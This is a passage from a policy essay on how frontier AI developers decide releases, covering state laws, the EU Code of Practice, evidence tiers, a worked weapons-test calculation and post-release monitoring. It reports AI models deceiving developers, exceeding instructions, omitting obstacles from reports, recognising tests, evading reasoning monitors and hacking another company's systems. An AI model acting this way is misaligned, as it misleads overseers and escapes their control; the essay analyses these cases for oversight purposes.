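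The developer in the weapons example could probably comply by publishing far less than the specimen page in the previous section. It could write that it had tested the model for biological risk, found the risk acceptable and used no outside evaluators. No state would require it to publish its pass rule, the number of prompts or its grader's error rate.

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful than the report. A developer that ran its weapons test ten times and published only the best result could be misleading the public even if the figure was accurate. It would have a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

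States can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write a vague one. A promise to keep dangerous answers below 1 in 1,000 creates more legal risk than a promise of "appropriate" testing. The developer can change a limit as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules would not have prevented Anthropic from redefining its threshold for AI research in July.

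An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of the law supports its point.

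### Incidents the states would not hear about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. They have 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines matter only if an incident fits the definition, which has four parts:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
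- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (September 2026) that SB 53 had not covered the OpenAI hack. The likely reason is the law's definition of a reportable incident. If a model breaks into another company's computers and does $10 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer probably has nothing to report unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill that Wiener wrote earlier.

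A reviewer therefore should not treat a clean record with the state as evidence that a developer's earlier models behaved well. The reviewer should ask the developer to list every case of unauthorised access, whether or not the law required a report.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The company does not have to submit any test results, and neither law lets officials refuse a filing because the model looks dangerous. In Illinois, a developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

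New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may be more important than the register. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make rules. It might use that power to specify what a transparency report should contain, but a rule requiring approval before release would probably go beyond the law.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. New York's legislators considered a similar requirement but left it out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

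From 2028, each large developer in Illinois has to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's signed report has to describe any material departures from the law, the developer's internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest among the staff.

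These terms settle some of the earlier questions about independence, particularly about ownership and payment. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it and sends the state the redacted copy. The act gives state officials no clear right to the full text, so a private auditor may see evidence that the government does not. Amending the act to give the attorney general the complete report in confidence would be a simple improvement.

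The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. The auditor does not have to test a model. If a framework commits the developer to testing a model on 100 prompts about weapons, and it does so, the auditor can find full compliance even though a test that small can rule out only failure rates above 3%. A good auditor would probably mention this limit in its recommendations, but the developer would not have to act on them.

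The audit also comes too late to affect most releases. A developer that releases three models in a year may receive a single report after all three are in use, and an unfavourable report does not by itself take any of them off the market. Cooley (2026), a law firm, suggests that SB 315 may begin a new phase of regulation based on verification as well as disclosure. That fairly describes its direction, though the auditor mainly verifies whether the company kept its promises.

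### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer harm that rules could have prevented. California responds by trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify what the companies say. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later.

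The Carnegie report identifies several trade-offs that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Covering smaller companies would catch more of the dangerous models but burden firms with few staff to spare. A detailed framework is easier to check, but it becomes outdated sooner and can lead officials to check paperwork instead of safety. A broad definition of an incident would have caught the OpenAI hack, but it could also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports.

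The approach makes sense for risks that nobody can yet measure well. It is harder to defend for a claim such as the one in the weapons example, which an outsider could test before release. So far California has relied much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report concludes that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that handles emergencies.

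### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk, whatever its revenue, must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

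The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before release. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. Under the Code, 20 business days is generally an appropriate length for the evaluators' testing.

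A signatory may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as an earlier model that qualifies as a safe point of comparison. The second is when the signatory looked early enough for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The exception for similar models works rather like the FDA's use of predicates, so a reviewer should ask which earlier model the developer chose and how thoroughly anyone tested it. The exception for failed searches is more worrying because few organisations can test frontier models, and one that is busy in the week before a launch might have been free a month earlier. The reviewer should ask for evidence of when the developer approached each evaluator, how much time and access it offered, and why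 each one declined.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois.

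The EU has the strongest of these regimes because a developer that ignores it could be fined and lose access to the EU market. But a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval of its report, so officials who find the report unconvincing will often have to act after people have begun to use the model. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve little once people had downloaded it.

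### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

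The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which might include operators of power grids or hospitals. The government helps choose those partners, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the White House postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation.

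The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part can release a model even if the NSA finds its test results alarming. The order covers only cyber capability, so the government could find a model unremarkable under this scheme even if it would greatly help someone make a biological weapon.

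In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders cannot catch a mistake, because the tests and the threshold are secret. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that a developer can do little to challenge a decision based on a classified record. Liu also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

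Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners.

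The proposal is practical, and a second team would probably catch some errors. It would do less to reduce concentrated authority, because the centres depend on the defence agencies for their work. An assessor that disagreed with the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. Liu's plan would be stronger if NIST or another civilian agency chose the assessors, and if the assessors published how often they disagreed with the NSA, without revealing the tests.

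Brianna Rosen of the think tank IAPS is more positive, and sees the classified tests and closer cooperation with industry as important steps towards managing security risks systematically. The order at least extends an offer that previously reached only a few companies. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements left out other developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

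The US government is stricter about the AI it buys. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes 2025 guidance that requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, in conditions that reflect real use. An independent reviewer within the agency then looks for gaps in the assessment. An agency could reject a model on these grounds, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

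### Proposals and pledges

Several plans would go further, but none yet binds developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Any federal bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A White House accord on outside evaluators is a pledge, not a legal requirement, and Australia's bill is not yet law.

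In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. An AI standards body without that legal backing could do little if a developer failed its tests and left.

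In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is closer to premarket review than anything now in force, though it would apply earlier, before the model was finished.

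Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell others about failed tests, and rules that make companies fix the problems testers find. The finding that companies gave no specific public response to most serious outside warnings supports her view. A law that required outside evaluation but let developers ignore the results would mostly improve documentation of the risks.

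California may act first. State legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that they want independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes another of the bills, SB 27, as much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, delay the use of new models in that research and potentially cap how fast capabilities advance. He endorses it because he thinks the situation is urgent, but says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

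## Reach the decision, and say when the evidence expires

Since no law yet requires outside approval, the developer makes the final decision, usually on incomplete evidence. It can release the model to everyone, to a limited group, or with stronger safeguards. It can also wait for more evidence or refuse to release that version.

### Choosing between the five options

A limited release suits an ability that is dangerous in most hands but valuable in some. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would initially be able to use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cyber configurations for vetted users. The developer also learns from a limited release, but mainly about the people included in it. Seeing how security professionals who have passed an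 identity check use the model tells the developer little about what anonymous criminals would do.

OpenAI combined this restriction with stronger safeguards for everyone. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever models used by outside customers use tools. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests and complete a restricted deployment period before wider internal use. Its staff paused any work that did not comply.

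A developer should wait to release a model when the test has failed to rule out a danger, and refuse to release it when the test has found a danger the developer can't fix. A developer that waits should write down what evidence is missing. Otherwise it may stop waiting when a competitor launches something, even if no one has learned more about the danger.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

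The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer should normally carry it, because the developer has the model, the records and the profits. IDx carried it when it applied to the FDA.

OpenAI partly accepts this in its April 2025 framework. It commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a "Critical" capability that duty begins during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued further that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now, so the company still decides when its documentation is good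 enough.

A developer with the burden of proof can still release a model, because it only has to support specific claims, such as a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, rather than prove the model safe. A reasonable objection to this burden is that delay also hurts people, by denying them a useful product. Suppose each month of delay costs the public $10 million in lost benefits, and one act of misuse would do $10 billion of damage. Another month of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that act by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the misuse would do only $20 million of damage, the month would have to lower the chance by more than 50 percentage points.

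The evidence required should depend on how reversible the release and its harms are, as well as how severe the harms could be. A developer can take down a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. When the likely harm is small and fixable, such as a wrongly booked flight, the developer can reasonably release on weaker evidence and expect critics to identify a specific danger. When people could die, the developer should have to show that the risk is below its limit.

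Competition complicates this. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A second dangerous model does add less risk than the first, but attackers can exploit whichever model has the weaker defences, and every company that relaxes its rules gives others an excuse to do the same. A developer that uses this exception should have to show that the rival model is just as useful for causing the particular harm.

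### Evidence tiers

The three tiers below are a synthesis of medical precedent and AI practice. No regulator or developer has adopted them.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Minor update, far from any threshold, with limited and reversible harms | Large gain in ability, or a result close to a threshold | Threshold crossed, mass casualties plausible, or weights open to download |
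| External validation | Outsiders review changed tests, rerun a sample and try hidden tasks | Outsiders review every test behind the claim, rerun results near the limit, and add expert red teaming | Two organisations review the tests, and outsiders rerun every decisive result and study human users where this is safe |
| Independence | One evaluator, with no payment that depends on findings and no developer veto | Two evaluators with different main funders, both free to add questions | The same, plus government testers for weapons risks |
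| Disclosure | Claim, pass rule, results and grader's error rates are public | The same, plus tasks and transcripts for evaluators and public reasons for redactions | The same, plus all decisive evidence for a government institute |
| If evidence is incomplete | Release with monitoring and a deadline for the missing tests | Release to a limited group, or wait | Wait |
| Fresh review due after | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

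The principle that evidence should rise with risk comes from medical regulation, as do the fixed claim, the locked version, outside test data and the public summary. Hidden tasks, red teaming, government weapons testers and limits on redaction come from AI practice and proposals. AI developers also accept the general idea of risk tiers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

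The review dates and default decisions are judgements with no direct precedent in either field. Medical precedent is also weakest in Tier 3, because clinical trials measure errors that are common enough to count. For a Tier 3 release, evaluators should aim for an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four AI Assurance Levels.

A developer should choose the tier based on what people could foreseeably do with the model, including uses the developer never intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature. A developer that can't decide between two tiers should therefore use the higher one.

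### Finishing the weapons example

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs the 3,000 prompts in its original protocol, and specialists confirm no failures among the flagged answers. As described earlier, the grader catches only 90% of harmful answers, and the developer sets aside the 30% of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising a test. The remaining 2,100 runs are equivalent to about 1,890 perfectly graded ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,890, or about 0.16%, which is above the limit of 0.1%. To meet the limit, the developer would have needed 3,000/(0.70 × 0.90), or about 4,760 runs.

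This calculation assumes that:

- the attempts are independent, and the remaining prompts still resemble real requests
- the specialists judged every flagged answer correctly
- the grader is as sensitive on this model's answers as it was in validation
- the model behaves in the remaining runs as it would with real users

Even if it set no runs aside, the developer would narrowly miss the limit, with a bound of 0.11%.

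| Choice | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone | The developer breaks its own pass rule. With 50,000 attempts a year, a failure rate of 0.16% would produce about 80 dangerous answers, compared with 50 at the limit |
| Release to a limited group | With 500 attempts a year, the same rate would produce fewer than one. But vetted users may be more skilled than the untrained users in the claim, so they need their own test |
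| Add safeguards | A second filter would have to stop at least 37% of the dangerous answers that get past the existing protections |
| Wait | The developer runs about 1,760 more prompts, if the model again recognises 30% of them |
| Refuse | Premature, because nobody has confirmed a failure |

Mass casualties are plausible, so this is a Tier 3 release and the developer should wait. Adding attempts after seeing a result would not bias this test, provided every attempt counts and the developer still allows no failures, although it often biases other tests. A model at the limit is no more likely to pass in two stages than in a single test of 4,760 prompts. The protocol should allow for the extra stage in advance. If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about an 85% chance of completing the additional prompts without a confirmed failure.

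The second filter is a reasonable alternative. A filter that only blocks answers can't make the earlier result worse, so the developer could test it separately. The test should use dangerous answers that got past the existing protections, because the new filter might miss them for the same reason.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in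 two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the main findings from its system card:

- It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.
- It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.
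- It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
- OpenAI changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak.

OpenAI shelved one model partly because it reported its actions less honestly than its predecessor, then released GPT-6.2, which was also less honest in its reporting than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. The decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 may have had a much milder form of the problem. But the system card's safety overview compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, so readers can't tell from it how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed.

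| An outsider could check | An outsider could not check |
|---|---|
| How the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra behaves | How GPT-6.1 Astra behaved |
| The published comparison with GPT-6 Astra | How far GPT-6.1 fell below the bar, and whether the bar stayed the same |
| SecureBio's tests of biological risks | Whether GPT-6.2 would have passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed |

Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't show how much test recognition affected them.

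OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling a planned launch, because a limit is of little use if it never stops one. It could have told outsiders much more, at almost no risk, by publishing the two tests' names, their pass marks and the scores of all three models.

### What safety frameworks say about the decision

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

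The frameworks are especially vague about decisions. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

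The ratings cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. OpenAI's cancelled launch shows that a company can decide against a release regardless of its framework. Some of the documents have also changed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a required level of protection, and stopping if the company can't reach it. For the weapons model, the company could write a rule that an outsider could check it had followed: "If the upper bound is above 0.1%, the head of safety must block the release. Only the board may overrule this, and it must publish its reasons before the release."

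### How devices change after approval

Makers of medical software usually want to improve it after the trial. In the United States, they can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, they list the changes they expect to make, explain how they will test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Later changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

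A plan for an imaginary eye-screening program might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Accept photographs from one additional model of camera |
| Test method | Photograph new patients with both cameras, and compare the software's results with a reading centre's grades |
| Limits | The same pass marks for sensitivity and specificity as in the original trial |
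| Reporting | Keep the full results on file, update the label and tell clinics what has changed |

If the new camera misses the pass marks, the maker can't add it under the plan. The maker also can't use the plan to add glaucoma screening, because that would change the device's intended use.

### A change control plan for a frontier model

AI developers already document some of the changes they make to models after release. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October for updated versions of two models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra. It had also added an appendix to the original Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These documents are useful, but they appear after the developer has decided to make the change. With a plan, outsiders would know beforehand which results should stop a change.

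A plan for a model has to rely more on testing than a plan for a device. Engineers can roughly predict the effects of a new camera, but training a model further may change abilities nobody meant to alter.

| Change | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Limited further training, if the model passes the decisive tests on new prompts and its capability scores stay within set limits | A new base model, or a capability score outside those limits |
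| Tools | A tool that evaluators have already tested with this model | A tool that creates a new route to harm, such as ordering laboratory supplies |
| Safeguards | A stricter filter, after a check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests | A looser filter, or the removal of account blocking |
| Use | More users of the same kind | Always-on agents, if the original test covered only short conversations |

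The limits should stay where they were at the original release. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up, as they can when each new medical device is compared only with the one before it.

Under this plan, a developer that updated its model every two weeks would need 26 sets of about 3,330 new prompts a year, or nearly 87,000 in total, even if the model recognised none of the tests. The developer would do better to combine small changes and test them together every few months.

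### When the evidence expires

The release claim should lose its support if any of these events occurs:

- The developer changes the model, tools, safeguards or users in a way that the plan doesn't allow.
- Somebody finds a jailbreak that reliably gets past the safeguards.
- A new method of elicitation raises the model's score on a dangerous task past its limit.
- The developer discovers that test prompts leaked into training, or that the grader was less accurate than it had reported.
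- Somebody steals or publishes the model's weights.
- Monitoring suggests a failure rate above the limit.
- The review date passes.

Errors in published tests are sometimes found after release. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The release didn't depend on that test, but a similar mistake in the weapons test would have removed the main reason for allowing the launch.

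When its evidence expires, the developer could have five working days to either show that the claim still holds, restrict access, or take the model down. If a jailbreak succeeds in getting weapons help from the model, the developer should restrict access first and investigate afterwards.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring real use can reveal failures that the test missed, but dangerous requests are rare. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with the weapons model in a year, and 50 of them contain usable dangerous help. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would catch 45 of the 50 and raise about a million false alarms. The developer would need a slower, more accurate second stage to cut the flags to a number specialists could read.

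The developer should also decide in advance how many dangerous answers in a month would trigger a review. If the model is exactly at its limit, the monitor should catch about four a month. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of months, so ten would be a sensible trigger. A count of zero is reassuring only if the developer regularly plants test cases to check that the monitor still works.

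Monitoring may be less reliable for a model's own misconduct than for misuse by customers, because newer models are better at hiding their reasoning from monitors. For its internal work with Astra, OpenAI set up the monitor to alert people who can stop the model. This is better than having somebody read a record a month later, but it still depends on the monitor detecting the misconduct.

US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products to the FDA, normally within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, so regulators don't depend entirely on the maker. State deadlines for reporting AI incidents are shorter but cover few events. A frontier developer should also tell its evaluators about any unauthorised access, confirmed dangerous answer or safeguard failure. It should give business customers a way to report problems directly to the evaluators.

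### Time and money

Developers rarely publish what safety testing costs. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means a fifth more computing than the model would otherwise need, a service that costs $50 million a month to run would cost $60 million with monitoring. The extra expense seems reasonable for a model with Critical cyber capabilities, but would be hard to justify for one that only summarises documents.

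Outside testing also takes time, but even SecureBio's short assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full public safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection.

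In the weapons example, suppose each prompt costs $200 to write, run and check. The 1,760 additional prompts would cost about $350,000. If preparing them delayed the launch by two weeks, and the developer lost $25 million in sales each week, the delay would cost $50 million, more than 100 times as much as the prompts. The developer could have avoided most of that loss by ordering 5,000 prompts at the start, for an extra $400,000.
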